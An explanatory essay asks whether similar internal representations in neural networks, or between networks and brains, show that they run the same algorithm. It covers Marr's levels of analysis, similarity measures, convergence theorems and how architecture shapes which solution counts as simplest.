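# Does similar internal structure mean the same computation? Representational convergence and architecture-dependent simplicity

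## What is being inferred, and from what

Representational convergence is the tendency of separately formed systems to develop similar internal representations of the same inputs. Most of these systems are artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed rule to the result and passes it on. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network does its task well. Two networks that started from different random weights, or learned from different data, often end up arranging their inputs internally in much the same way. Researchers also find some of this similarity between networks and brains. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality.

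Many people further conclude that systems with similar internal structure compute the same thing in the same way. This conclusion is about the steps that produce an output, and inferring those steps from measured patterns of activity requires an argument about how learning works.

### Function, algorithm and implementation

Two systems that "compute the same thing" may share a function or an algorithm. A system's function is its mapping from inputs to outputs, and its algorithm is the sequence of intermediate steps by which it computes that function. To multiply 24 by 25, someone who learned long multiplication works out 24 × 5 = 120 and 24 × 20 = 480, then adds them to get 600. Someone else notices that 25 is a quarter of 100, divides 24 by 4 to get 6, and writes two zeros after it. Their correct answers are identical, but we could tell the two people apart from their scratch paper, since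 one sheet has 120 and 480 on it and the other has a 6. Their mistakes might also differ, because long multiplication goes wrong when someone forgets a carry, while the second method gets awkward when the number does not divide by four.

The standard way of drawing this distinction comes from the neuroscientist David Marr. *The Philosophy and the Approach* (Marr, 1982), the first chapter of his book on vision, argues that nobody fully understands an information-processing device without understanding it at three levels, and uses a supermarket cash register as an example. The top level is what the device does and why. The register adds because addition is the only operation that fits the rules of shopping: the order of the goods does not matter, buying nothing costs nothing, and a refund cancels a purchase. The middle level is how the device does this, which involves a way of writing numbers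 and an algorithm for that notation, such as adding the rightmost digits first and carrying. The bottom level is the physical device. Different devices can run the same algorithm. A child with a pencil may add by the same algorithm as the register's transistors, and Marr mentions a machine made of Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, that plays a standard unbeatable game of tic-tac-toe.

Marr had encountered the gap between function and algorithm in his own research. He and Tomaso Poggio devised two algorithms for the same problem, stereo vision, which is the recovery of depth from small differences between the two eyes' images. Experiments on human perception suggested that the brain uses something roughly like the later algorithm rather than the earlier one.

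*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies the scheme to the networks behind chatbots. The top level is comparatively easy to describe, because engineers write the training objective, which is to predict the next piece of text. The algorithm emerges from training, spread over billions of weights, and researchers have to work it out afterwards.

An algorithm also includes how its intermediate results depend on one another, not just the order in which they appear. In long multiplication, for example, changing the 480 to 490 before the final addition changes the answer to 610. Causal structure is the pattern of which internal states depend on which others and how each would change if someone altered another. An implementation is a particular arrangement of parts that realises a given causal structure. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal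 Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that causal abstraction, a theory of such dependences, is the right tool for saying when a system implements a computation.

### Architecture and hardware

Marr's bottom level covers both architecture and hardware, which can vary independently in neural networks. The architecture is the fixed plan of which parts exist, how they connect and which operations each can perform in one step. Training changes the weights but not the architecture. The hardware is the physical material that runs the system, such as neurons or chips, and it affects how much energy, space and time the system needs and how noisy it is. The same network can run on a data-centre processor or, more slowly, on a phone with practically the same outputs, and one chip can run many architectures.

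The earlier paper *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology* (Marr, 1976) comes closer to this division. It describes four levels, with a layer of "mechanisms" (adders, multipliers, memories) between the algorithm and the physical components. Its example is the Fourier transform, which breaks a signal into its component frequencies. An engineer with fast digital memory, adders and multipliers will use the fast Fourier transform, a serial algorithm, while one with a laser and photographic plates will use a parallel optical algorithm. Both algorithms compute the same function, and the available mechanisms determine which one is used.

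Hardware influences which mechanisms are efficient. A brain has roughly ten thousand times as many connections as nerve cells, and Marr attributed this to biological wires, which can grow individually and in three dimensions. The conventional computers of his day had about as many connections as logic gates, because their wiring was more or less flat. Parallel methods that suit a brain were therefore often less efficient on these computers than performing the same operations one after another.

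### Representations and how to compare them

Marr defined a representation as a system for making certain information explicit. Thirty-seven, for example, is 37 in decimal and 100101 in binary. Decimal makes it easy to see whether a number is a power of ten and hard to see whether it is a power of two, and binary does the reverse. Neural network researchers use the word more narrowly, to mean the pattern of internal activity that a system produces for an input. This pattern is usually written as a vector, a list of numbers with one entry for each unit. As in Marr's example, two vectors can carry the same information in forms that are easier or harder for a later stage to use.

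Suppose two networks each process the same 1,000 photographs, and the layer of interest has 512 units in one network and 768 in the other. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the methods, represents each network's activity as a table with a row for every input and a column for every unit. The columns of the two tables do not correspond, because there are different numbers of them and the order of the units is arbitrary even when the numbers are equal. Each row, however, represents the same photograph in both tables. A similarity score, which is a number that measures how alike two sets of representations are, uses this correspondence between rows.

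Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares two networks by the relations between their responses to different photographs. After subtracting each unit's average activity, the researcher calculates how similar a network's vectors are for every pair of photographs. This gives a 1,000 by 1,000 table for each network, whatever its number of units. CKA then measures how well the two tables agree, much as a correlation would, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reordering the units, rotating the whole cloud of vectors, or stretching it equally in all directions leaves the score unchanged.

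Nearest-neighbour overlap keeps only the local part of this information. For each photograph, the researcher lists the ten others with the closest vectors in one network, does the same for the other network, and counts the photographs on both lists. Seven shared photographs give 0.7, and the score is the average over all photographs. The score does not depend on whether distant photographs, such as a cat and a cathedral, are equally far apart in the two networks. Huh and colleagues used a measure of this kind.

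Researchers usually compare networks with brains by fitting a linear map. As *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) describes the method, they record from electrodes or brain-scan voxels while a person or animal receives some stimuli, then look for a weighted sum of the network's units that reproduces each recording. The score is the share of the variation that the weighted sums predict, preferably on stimuli not used in the fitting, because with more units than stimuli some set of weights will reproduce almost any recording exactly. The score also depends on which system is used to predict the other. A network that represents both the breed and the posture of a dog may predict one that represents only the breed, while the second network fails to predict the first.

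These methods don't require individual units in one network to have counterparts in the other. *Universality*, a set of course notes by Yao and Feucht (2024), distinguishes agreement about which inputs resemble each other from "Rosetta neurons", which are individual units in different models that respond to the same patterns. A raw similarity score means little unless it is compared with the score expected by chance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that unrelated representations share on average k/(n − 1) of their neighbours, where k is the number of neighbours listed for each input and n is the number of inputs. With ten neighbours and 1,000 photographs, that is about one per cent. For the usual uncorrected form of CKA, the chance level grows with the number of units relative to the number of inputs, so two wide networks can score well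 above zero even if they have nothing in common.

### The inference

The argument from similar representations to a shared computation has four steps:

1. Learning favours simple solutions.
2. Few solutions to a hard task are simple.
3. So separate systems that learn the same hard task find the same solution.
4. Similar representations are the sign that they have found it.

Hammond (2026) states the argument plainly in *Time to take AI consciousness seriously*. Learning is compression, he writes, and compression is like packing a suitcase, which can be done badly in endless ways but well in only a few. He then argues that networks in a similar enough environment should arrive at brain-like solutions, perhaps including whatever consciousness does for people. Huh and colleagues give steps 1 and 2 a more technical form. They propose that deep networks are biased toward simple fits to their data,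 that this bias strengthens as the networks grow, and that each additional task rules out some of the representations that would otherwise have worked. Yamins and Nayebi prove a version of the idea for networks that use as few parts as a hard task allows.

Steps 1 to 3 are predictions of what learning should produce, based on how it works. Step 4 is an inference from an observation back to its cause, and it can fail even where the first three steps hold.

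The forward half has a hidden premise, that "simple" means the same for both systems. Hammond nearly states it when he says that convergence is unsurprising "provided their learning algorithms share a bias for simplicity". But two learners can both prefer simple solutions and still disagree about which solutions are simple. Someone who writes in decimal can multiply by 25 quickly by multiplying by 100, which only takes adding two zeros, and then dividing by four. In binary, dividing by four is the easy step (24 is 11000, and dropping two zeros leaves 110, which is 6), while multiplying by 100 takes more work. A machine that calculates in binary and searches for the method that takes it the least work has no particular reason to go through 100. Simplicity always means a low score on some measure, such as the number of steps or the length of wiring, and the score depends partly on the architecture.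 Yamins and Nayebi measure the difficulty of a task by the number of nonlinear units it forces a layer to use, counted over networks with one fixed overall plan. The premise holds by construction within that setting, but this doesn't establish that it holds between a network and a brain.

The backward half, step 4, is false if it means that similar representations guarantee the same algorithm. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2026) analysed two-layer linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly, and found that two networks can have similar representations but different functions, or the reverse. Networks that compute different functions cannot share a whole algorithm. They also found that representation and function are much less free to vary independently in networks that tolerate noise in their weights, which is a reason not to dismiss similarity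 altogether.

How strongly convergence supports a shared algorithm depends on a likelihood ratio, which is the probability that two networks converge if they run the same algorithm divided by the probability that they converge if they run different ones. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that these probabilities are 0.9 and 0.6. Observing convergence then multiplies the odds of a shared algorithm by 1.5, so someone who started at 50 per cent should move to 60, and someone who started at 20 per cent should move to about 27. Raising the 0.9 to 1 would increase the ratio only to about 1.67, while lowering the 0.6 to 0.1 would increase it to 9 and move someone who started at 50 per cent to 90.

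So most of the disagreement ought to be about how often *different* algorithms produce similar representations. This could happen often, because two photographs of cats resemble each other before any network processes them, and any system that tells cats from lorries has to separate the two somewhere. More examples do not necessarily help. Five independent observations that each multiply the odds by 1.5 would together multiply them by about 7.6, but if the networks are similar because they all learned from the same sort of photographs, five pairs may be only slightly stronger evidence than one.

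The answer matters in practice to interpretability researchers, who try to explain how a trained network turns its input into its output. If two models run the same algorithm, an explanation found in one should largely carry over to the other. If they only have similar representations, the explanation may fail in the second model despite a high similarity score. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper and lower bounds that relate the similarity of two networks' representations to whether their interpretations are equivalent. The paper defines similarity by how well a linear map fits, and suggests that a more general theory would need broader notions of representation and similarity.

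## The case that similar internal structure shows a shared computation

In 2015 it was an open question whether two networks that perform equally well have learned the same things inside. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of one image-recognition network on ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. The copies started from different random weights, and each correctly classified just under 59 per cent of the photographs kept back for testing. The researchers recorded the activity of every unit on these photographs. For each unit in one network, they looked for the unit in another whose activity rose and fell with it most closely.

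In the first layer, the best-matched pairs of units had correlations close to 1, and the worst about 0.3. The networks shared a core of units, but each also had units with no counterpart in the other. Li and colleagues suggested that some mismatches may arise because networks use different numbers of units to represent the same thing. If one network represents human faces with six units and another with five, the sixth has no partner, even though both networks represent faces equally well. The researchers also found that weighted sums of a group of units in one network could reproduce a group in another, so the groups carried the same information but divided it differently among their units.

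Chris Olah and colleagues turned this partial agreement into a general conjecture in *Zoom In* (2020), an essay about how image networks work inside. They defined a feature as a pattern that a network detects, such as a curve, and a circuit as a group of features together with the weights that connect them. Their universality hypothesis is that similar features and circuits form across different models and tasks. They had found curve detectors and a few other kinds of unit in several networks with different designs, but they presented the hypothesis as speculative. Because it covers circuits, it is a claim about algorithms as well as representations. In one network, for example, a car detector adds up evidence from window detectors in the upper part of the picture and wheel detectors in the lower part. If the hypothesis is right, car detectors in other networks should work in a similar way.

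### A shared model of the world

Huh and colleagues extended the conjecture from single units to whole representations, and from image networks to networks of any kind. They first compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training data and objective. They grouped the models by performance on a standard set of visual tasks and measured nearest-neighbour overlap within each group. The strong models arranged a set of photographs of places in much the same way, with more variation among the weak models.

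Huh and colleagues then compared vision models with language models by giving the vision models pictures from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. They checked whether the pictures closest to a given picture were also the ones whose captions were closest to its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more it agreed with the vision models. But the overlap reached only 0.16, where 1 would mean identical neighbours, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the rest is noise or a real difference. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) calls the measured alignment between models "rather weak". *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the link between performance and similarity appears only when similarity is measured by nearest-neighbour overlap. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026),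 the recalibrated measurements of Gröger and colleagues suggest that part of the reported alignment may be spurious correlation.

Huh and colleagues also cite stitching experiments, in which researchers join the front half of one network to the back half of another through a single learned layer of weighted sums and check whether the hybrid still does the task. Lenc and Vedaldi found in 2015 that this worked for two vision networks, one trained on ImageNet and the other on photographs of places, and that early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. Others have connected a vision model to a language model with one linear map and obtained good answers to questions about pictures. A working hybrid is in one respect better evidence than a high similarity score, because the back half has to use what the front half produces, but the test doesn't examine the steps inside each half.

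Huh and colleagues propose three causes of convergence:

- **Many tasks.** A representation that has to serve for recognising dogs, judging distances and reading signs must meet the requirements of all three tasks, and fewer representations do that than serve for any one of them. More training data has the same effect, because each example is a further requirement.
- **Capacity.** If a best representation exists, two small networks may both be unable to reach it and settle on different approximations. Two large networks may both reach it, even with different architectures.
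- **Simplicity bias.** Among the solutions that fit the data, large networks tend towards the simplest. Engineers encourage this, for example by penalising large weights, but ordinary training already leans that way.

The second cause depends on the third. A network with a billion weights has many more ways to fit the same data than one with a million, so greater capacity alone could just as well make networks less alike. Braun and colleagues partly tested which pressures are strong enough to prevent this. In their networks, tolerance of noise in the weights tied the representation to the task, but good generalisation and tolerance of noisy inputs did not. So a general preference for solutions that work on new data may not be enough to make networks converge.

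For one idealised case, Huh and colleagues derive what the shared representation would be. Their world is a sequence of separate events. A camera or a written record registers every event in its own way, without losing any or confusing one with another. A network learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together in time from pairs picked at random. It does this best when the dot product of two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching entries) equals the pointwise mutual information of the pair, up to a constant:

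PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are the probabilities of each on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rain and umbrellas each turn up in 10 per cent of moments. If they were independent, they would coincide in 1 per cent. If they coincide in 5 per cent, the ratio of P(a, b) to P(a)P(b) is 5, and its natural logarithm is about 1.6. These frequencies are properties of the events, so they are the same for the camera and the written record, and networks trained on either should learn the same table of dot products. Huh and colleagues tested this on colours and found that co-occurrences of colours in images and of colour words in text gave roughly the same arrangement, which also resembled human judgements of which colours look alike.

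The derivation explains why networks trained on quite different data might converge. But it determines only the dot products, not the steps that produce them, so two networks could have the same dot products while running different algorithms.

It also depends on strict conditions. No caption contains everything in a photograph, and a belief in freedom of speech, an example from Huh and colleagues, is hard to convey in a photograph. They found that more detailed captions raised the overlap with vision models, as one would expect if missing information partly explained the low scores. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but rejects the Platonic explanation. One of its objections is that a probability distribution over events is not a representation, so representations cannot converge to it.

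Some of the similarity may also come simply from engineers' choices. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often aim for human-like systems, and that designs suited to the available chips are more likely to succeed.

### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021) had already named the first of the three causes the contravariance principle in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. The principle is that the harder the task, the smaller the set of systems that can do it. They define task A as harder than task B if every solution to A also solves B. For example, many different networks can distinguish two simple shapes on a plain grey background, but far fewer can sort real photographs into 1,000 categories. Cao and Yamins argue that any system that can do the second task probably has the right functional parts in the right arrangement. Two such systems should then be similar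 in the ways that matter for the task, much as fins evolved separately in several lineages of swimming animals.

Cao and Yamins say that the principle is a tautology. If every solution to A also solves B, then A cannot have more solutions than B. But having fewer solutions does not necessarily make them more similar. An easy task might have ten solutions, numbered 1 to 10 so that similar solutions have close numbers. A harder task might leave only 4, 5 and 6, which resemble one another, or only 1 and 10, which differ more than any other pair. Cao and Yamins call their strategy a heuristic and do not claim that any task has a unique solution. They also describe the possible solutions "given the architecture class", so they are comparing systems that share a general design.

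Based on this principle, Cao and Yamins recommend that neuroscientists use difficult, natural tasks in experiments. They argue that a simplified task has many solutions unlike the brain's, although experimenters usually prefer the simplest version because it is easier to control and understand.

Cao and Yamins's second argument goes from observed similarity back to its cause. It adapts the "no-miracles" argument in the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of our theories would be a miracle if they were not at least roughly true. Their example, taken from the philosopher Ronald Giere, is the discovery of the structure of DNA. X-ray photographs would very probably show a particular pattern of spots if the molecule had the structure that Watson and Crick proposed, but would be unlikely to show it if the structure were very different. Cao and Yamins see a similar case in networks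 that learned only to label photographs and yet predict the responses of neurons in the monkey visual system. They argue that this success would be a wild coincidence without some deep similarity between network and brain.

The standard objection, which Cao and Yamins credit to Colin Howson, is that the argument works only if a false theory would be very unlikely to succeed, and that its defenders have to show this separately. Cao and Yamins reply that there are vastly more ways to get the neural responses wrong than right. They point to comparisons in which untrained networks, shallower networks and the wrong layers of the right network all predicted the responses less well.

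These comparisons show that a match is hard to get by accident. They are less informative about networks that sort photographs just as well by different steps, the most important case for inferring a shared algorithm. The no-miracles argument would be strong if such networks usually failed to predict the neurons, but if they usually succeeded, a match would be evidence of little more than a shared task.

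### A theorem about layers and units

Yamins and Nayebi gave the contravariance principle a mathematical form in 2026. In the networks they mainly analyse, each unit adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs, then applies a nonlinear rule such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

They define two kinds of alignment between networks at a given layer. Weak alignment means that an affine map (weighted sums plus constants) converts one network's sums into the other's for every input in the task, without losing information. Strong alignment means that the units of the two networks pair off, with each unit a rescaled copy of its partner. The first theorem shows that for a hard enough task, weak alignment at two neighbouring layers guarantees strong alignment at the earlier one.

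This may seem surprising, because an affine map can mix units together. Suppose that network A has two units with the sums x and y, while the corresponding units in network B have x + y and x − y. Each pair of sums can be calculated from the other, so the networks are weakly aligned. Now take two inputs, one with x = −1 and y = 1, and the other with x = −1 and y = −1:

| | Network A, before and after ReLU | Network B, before and after ReLU |
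|---|---|---|
| First input | (−1, 1) → (0, 1) | (0, −2) → (0, 0) |
| Second input | (−1, −1) → (0, 0) | (−2, 0) → (0, 0) |

Network B has lost the difference between the two inputs, and no later layer can restore it. If A's next layer uses that difference, the networks cannot be weakly aligned at that layer. More generally, a ReLU unit puts a bend in the network's response at the inputs where the unit's weighted sum crosses zero, and an affine map cannot remove or move that bend. Two networks that are weakly aligned both before and after the ReLU step must therefore have bends at the same inputs, so they have the same units up to scaling.

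The guaranteed fraction of matching units depends on the task. If a layer has d units, and a network with this overall plan needs at least m useful nonlinear units in that layer to do the task, then at least m/d of the layer's units have a match. In a layer of 512 units, a task that requires 400 guarantees a match for 78 per cent of them, and one that requires 50 guarantees a match for only about 10 per cent. Yamins and Nayebi expect the fraction to be moderate or high in many real networks, because larger models keep improving, which suggests that the extra units are useful. Measuring it would take further experiments, such as removing units or retraining networks with narrower layers.

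The second theorem assumes much less, requiring only weak alignment at the last layer compared. For the output layer, this means that the two networks compute the same function up to an affine map. If the earlier layers are minimal, strong alignment then follows at each of them in turn, moving back towards the input. Yamins and Nayebi call this "zippering". The formal proof also matches the weights that lead out of each unit, so changing a unit in one network has the same effect on later layers as changing its counterpart in the other, once the scales are adjusted. When these conditions hold, the two networks share an algorithm in the full sense.

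A layer is "minimal" here if each unit makes its own identifiable contribution. In a ReLU network, the task's inputs must fall on both sides of every unit's bend, and the next layer must use every unit's output. No unit may be a rescaled or reversed copy of another, no group of units may cancel to leave only an affine function, and each unit must have part of its bend that no other unit shares. This definition rules out redundancy within a layer, but it does not require the network to be the simplest way of doing the task, which would depend on the architectures being compared.

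The formal theorem also requires the two networks to have the same depth, width and activation function, which can be ReLU or softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Yamins and Nayebi add that the proof extends to networks of different depth or width if their layers can be paired step by step and the units that matter can be matched. They prove a related result for transformers, the architecture behind most chatbots. A transformer has a main stream, which carries results from layer to layer, and side branches that read from it and add to it. Weak alignment spreads through the main stream, but the matches between individual parts appear only in the side branches.

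Even then, the theorem allows for exceptions, which make up a vanishingly small share of all possible weight settings. A network with random weights would almost never be one. Trained weights are not random, but Yamins and Nayebi see no reason why training should favour the exceptions, and they leave the question to future work.

Real networks also match only approximately, so Yamins and Nayebi prove a version of the theorem that allows for errors. The bound on the error may grow at each step back towards the input. If it doubled each time, an error at the output could become 32 times as large after five layers. The guarantee depends on the square of the error, which would be about 1,000 times as large. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the growth for standard architectures, so it is unclear how much the theorem guarantees for any given pair of networks.

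An earlier experiment by Thobani and colleagues, which Yamins and Nayebi discuss, compared image networks that had the same architecture and task but different random starting weights. The networks were close to linearly aligned before each nonlinear step, less aligned after it, and more aligned again in the next layer's sums. Yamins and Nayebi take this as a sign that the nonlinear units are necessary. But if the units matched as exactly as the second theorem predicts, they would still match after the nonlinear step, because ReLU preserves the match between a unit and a positively rescaled copy of it. These networks therefore fit the theorem only approximately.

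The theorem does not prove the Platonic hypothesis either, because it covers two solutions to the same task, while Huh and colleagues compared networks that had learned different tasks from different kinds of data. Yamins and Nayebi expect much lower alignment in that case, and consider the evidence for it mostly empirical so far.

### Tests and proofs for systems that change over time

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, tested the contravariance principle on 3,400 recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and carries its activity forward from each step to the next. The networks learned one of four tasks:

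- remembering the last signal on each of several channels
- comparing two pulses separated by a delay
- producing a wave of a requested frequency
- keeping track of a position from speed and direction

The researchers made the tasks harder mainly by adding channels. For the comparison task, they also tried longer delays and a version that required the network to report both the size and the sign of the difference. They trained 50 networks from different random starts on each task and stopped when the networks reached a similar level of error.

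They then compared the networks' dynamics and weights. To compare dynamics, or how activity changes from step to step, they fitted a linear rule to each network that predicts its next state from earlier activity, and measured how far apart the rules were after rotating them into the closest alignment. To compare weights, they put the units in the best matching order and measured the distance between the networks' connections.

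Harder tasks made the networks' dynamics more alike and their weights less alike. Performance also varied less from network to network when delays or trials were twice as long as those in training. The ordering of the units cannot explain the differences in the weights, because the comparison had already allowed for it. Huang and colleagues suggest that a harder task moves a network's weights further from their random starting values, so networks that start with different weights end up further apart.

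This is good evidence for the principle, since how activity changes over time is closer to an algorithm than a single snapshot is. It is weaker support for inferring a shared algorithm from ordinary similarity scores. When Huang and colleagues compared the networks' representations ignoring how they changed over time, the factors that had made the dynamics more alike did not have the same effect.

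Wider networks were also more alike in dynamics, weights and behaviour when the researchers held constant how much the networks changed their internal features during training. This fits the capacity argument of Huh and colleagues, but fits less well with Cao and Yamins's suggestion that smaller networks, just large enough for the task, would be more constrained.

All 3,400 networks had the same type of architecture, with the same nonlinear rule and the same basic plan of connections. They differed in features such as width, training settings and starting weights. The study therefore shows that a harder task can make networks of one type more alike, but it does not test whether a recurrent network and a transformer would find the same solution.

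*Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (Cifuentes, August 2026) approaches the question without assuming a particular kind of neural network. It studies transducers, which are abstract machines that receive inputs, move between hidden states and produce outputs with certain probabilities. One example has two states and two buttons. Pressing "continue" makes its output alternate between 0 and 1, and pressing "stay" freezes it for a step. A four-state machine can behave identically, but less efficiently. A homomorphism maps one machine's states to another's while preserving their transitions and outputs, and here it maps the four states onto the two.

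Earlier work had shown that for some kinds of transducer, all machines with the same behaviour can be mapped onto a single smallest one. Cifuentes asked whether this still holds when the behaviour is only similar, as it would be for two models trained on slightly different data. He proved that it does for two kinds of machine, under certain conditions:

- **Linear transducers**, whose states are vectors and whose steps are linear maps. The behaviour must be simple enough to need only finitely many dimensions. The smallest machines for all sufficiently close behaviours then map onto the smallest machine for the original behaviour, with an error proportional to the difference in behaviour.
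- **Predictive transducers**, in which the previous state, the input and the output together determine the next state. A similar result holds if the machine's states differ clearly enough in what they predict.

How this applies to neural networks depends on whether trained models contain machines of these kinds. Cifuentes cites experiments that found partial evidence of predictive machines. He knows of no experiments that have found linear machines, though he thinks they are a natural fit for networks that store everything as vectors.

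He proved the opposite for transducers in general. Some simple behaviours have implementations so different in structure that no mapping connects them, even approximately. The convergence results hold only when there are limits on how the machine may represent its state or move to the next one.

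## Why the simplest implementation depends on the architecture

Yamins and Nayebi's theorem and the experiments by Huang and colleagues both compare networks of one general design. The main objection to inferring a shared computation concerns systems with different architectures, such as a recurrent network and a transformer, or a network and a brain. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A solution is simple only according to some cost measure, such as the number of steps it takes.
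2. An architecture fixes which operations a system can perform in one step, so it affects what each solution costs.
3. Two learners that each find their own cheapest solution may therefore find different ones.

Two architectures may differ only in how they implement the same algorithm. For example, a recurrent network can keep a running total in one place and update it with the same weights at every input, while a network without recurrence needs a separate layer for each update. The causal structure is the same in both, but it is built from different parts. Alternatively, the simplest algorithm may differ between architectures, as it does between decimal and binary for multiplying by 25. This would be a more serious problem for inferring a shared algorithm from similar representations.

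Even on one architecture, which solution is simplest can depend on whether simplicity means fewer steps or a shorter description. Someone could multiply any two numbers below 100 in one step by looking up the answer in a table with 10,000 entries. Long multiplication takes many steps but has a shorter description, because it needs only a 100-entry table for single digits.

### Simplicity on two machines

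The cost measure with the best-developed theory is Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces a given object. The length depends on which machine runs the program, so K_U(x) stands for the complexity of x on machine U. The machine has to be universal, meaning that it can run any other computer's programs with the help of an interpreter, a program that translates the other computer's instructions. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine can matter:

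K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

Here c is the length of an interpreter for V's programs, written for U. Putting this interpreter in front of the shortest program that produces x on V gives a program that produces x on U. The same interpreter works for every x, so c does not depend on x. A similar inequality holds in the other direction, usually with a different constant.

This still leaves room for disagreement about which of two things is simpler. Suppose that two mechanisms, A and B, do the same task, with these invented costs in bits:

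| | Cost on U | Cost on V |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism A | 100 | 160 |
| Mechanism B | 140 | 130 |

A is 40 bits simpler than B on U but 30 bits more complex on V. The theorem allows this as long as the interpreters are long enough. Moving A from U to V adds 60 bits, so the interpreter for that direction must be at least 60 bits long. Moving B from V to U adds 10 bits, so the other interpreter must be at least 10 bits long.

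To find out when a ranking is safe, let *a* be the length of the interpreter that runs U's programs on V, and *b* the length of the one that runs V's programs on U. Then:

K_V(A) ≤ K_U(A) + a

K_V(B) ≥ K_U(B) − b

Subtracting the first line from the second gives:

K_V(B) − K_V(A) ≥ [K_U(B) − K_U(A)] − (a + b)

So if A's lead on U is greater than a + b, the theorem guarantees that A is also simpler on V. Otherwise, A may still be simpler on V, but there is no guarantee. With interpreters of 60 and 10 bits, the guarantee requires a lead of more than 70 bits, and A's lead is only 40. If B took 240 bits on U instead of 140, A's lead would be 140 bits, and A would be simpler on V by at least 70.

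### Three ways to compute parity

Kolmogorov complexity ignores how long a program runs, whereas neural networks differ a great deal in how much they can do at once. Parity is a standard small example. The parity of a string of binary digits is 0 if it contains an even number of ones, and 1 if it contains an odd number. The string 10110010 contains four ones, so its parity is 0. There are at least three ways to work this out:

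- Keep a running bit that starts at 0 and flips at every one. After each digit, the bit is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. This takes eight updates in sequence.
- Combine the digits in a tree. Write 1 for each pair of neighbours that differ and 0 for each pair that match, which gives 1001, then 11, then 0. This takes seven operations but only three layers, because the operations within a layer can happen at the same time.
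- Add up all the digits at once, which gives 4, and test whether the sum is even.

These are different algorithms. Flipping the running bit at any point flips the answer, for example, while changing the sum from 4 to 6 leaves the answer as it was. Their costs also grow differently as the string gets longer:

| Method | Stages in sequence, 8 digits | Stages in sequence, 1,000 digits | What a single step must handle |
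|---|---|---|---|
| Running bit | 8 | 1,000 | One bit and one digit |
| Tree | 3 | 10 | Two bits |
| Sum and test | 2 | 2 | Every digit at once, then any count from 0 to 1,000 |

The running bit suits a recurrent network because the network reads one digit at a time. A transformer processes all positions together. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, and a small feedforward network then transforms each position's result separately. If the weights are equal, attention yields the proportion of ones, from which the network can recover their number. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that a single transformer layer can compute parity this way. A transformer would need one layer for each digit to use the running bit instead.

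Testing whether the count is even is the difficult step, because with ordinary units the feedforward network in this construction has to store the right answer for each possible count. If some of its units apply a sine, which repeats at regular intervals, it doesn't need to store those answers. Changing one component can therefore make a step of an algorithm easier to implement.

Liu and colleagues also trained networks on random strings of 100 digits, half of them ones on average. The transformers did well on new strings of the same sort. When the proportion of ones changed, their accuracy fell, and it was worst for counts of ones that had been rare in training. An LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, remained perfectly accurate. The transformers' errors would be expected if they had learned to count the ones and then look up whether the count was even. Liu and colleagues found some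 attention patterns consistent with this explanation but did not work out the trained networks' full algorithms.

### What fits into a fixed number of layers

Parity is one of many tasks in which a system has a finite number of states and each input determines the next state. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can do any task of this kind with a depth that grows only as the logarithm of the sequence's length. The construction resembles the tree for parity, but it combines tables instead of digits. Each input has a table that lists the next state for every possible current state. Two neighbouring tables combine into one that describes the effect of both inputs, and repeating this gives one table for the whole sequence.

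For many of these tasks, a fixed number of layers is enough at any length. A likely exception is keeping track of five objects as they swap places. A one-layer recurrent network can do this by storing which of the 120 possible arrangements is current and updating it after each swap. The limit for transformers involves two classes of problem from complexity theory. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve, using gates that check whether at least a certain number of their inputs are on. NC¹ contains those that circuits of simpler gates can solve with a depth that grows as the logarithm of the input's length. Transformers with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can only solve problems in TC⁰, and the five-object task is among the hardest in NC¹. Most researchers believe that TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, but nobody has proved it.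 If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track the five objects through arbitrarily many swaps.

Recurrent models do not always avoid this limit. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) proves that models such as S4 and Mamba also stay within TC⁰. These models carry a state from one input to the next but update it linearly, so all the states can be computed in parallel, which speeds up training.

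They then trained several kinds of network on three tasks, each with 60 possible states. One task was addition on a 60-hour clock. The other two used operations whose order matters, and one of these involved rearranging five objects. A recurrent network needed only one layer for all three tasks at every length tested. Transformers, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as sequences got longer in the two tasks where order matters. Theory predicts this for the five-object task. For the other, theory does not rule out a solution of fixed depth, so one may exist that the networks were unable to find. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) reports a similar gap between what multi-layer diagonal SSMs can represent and what they learn.

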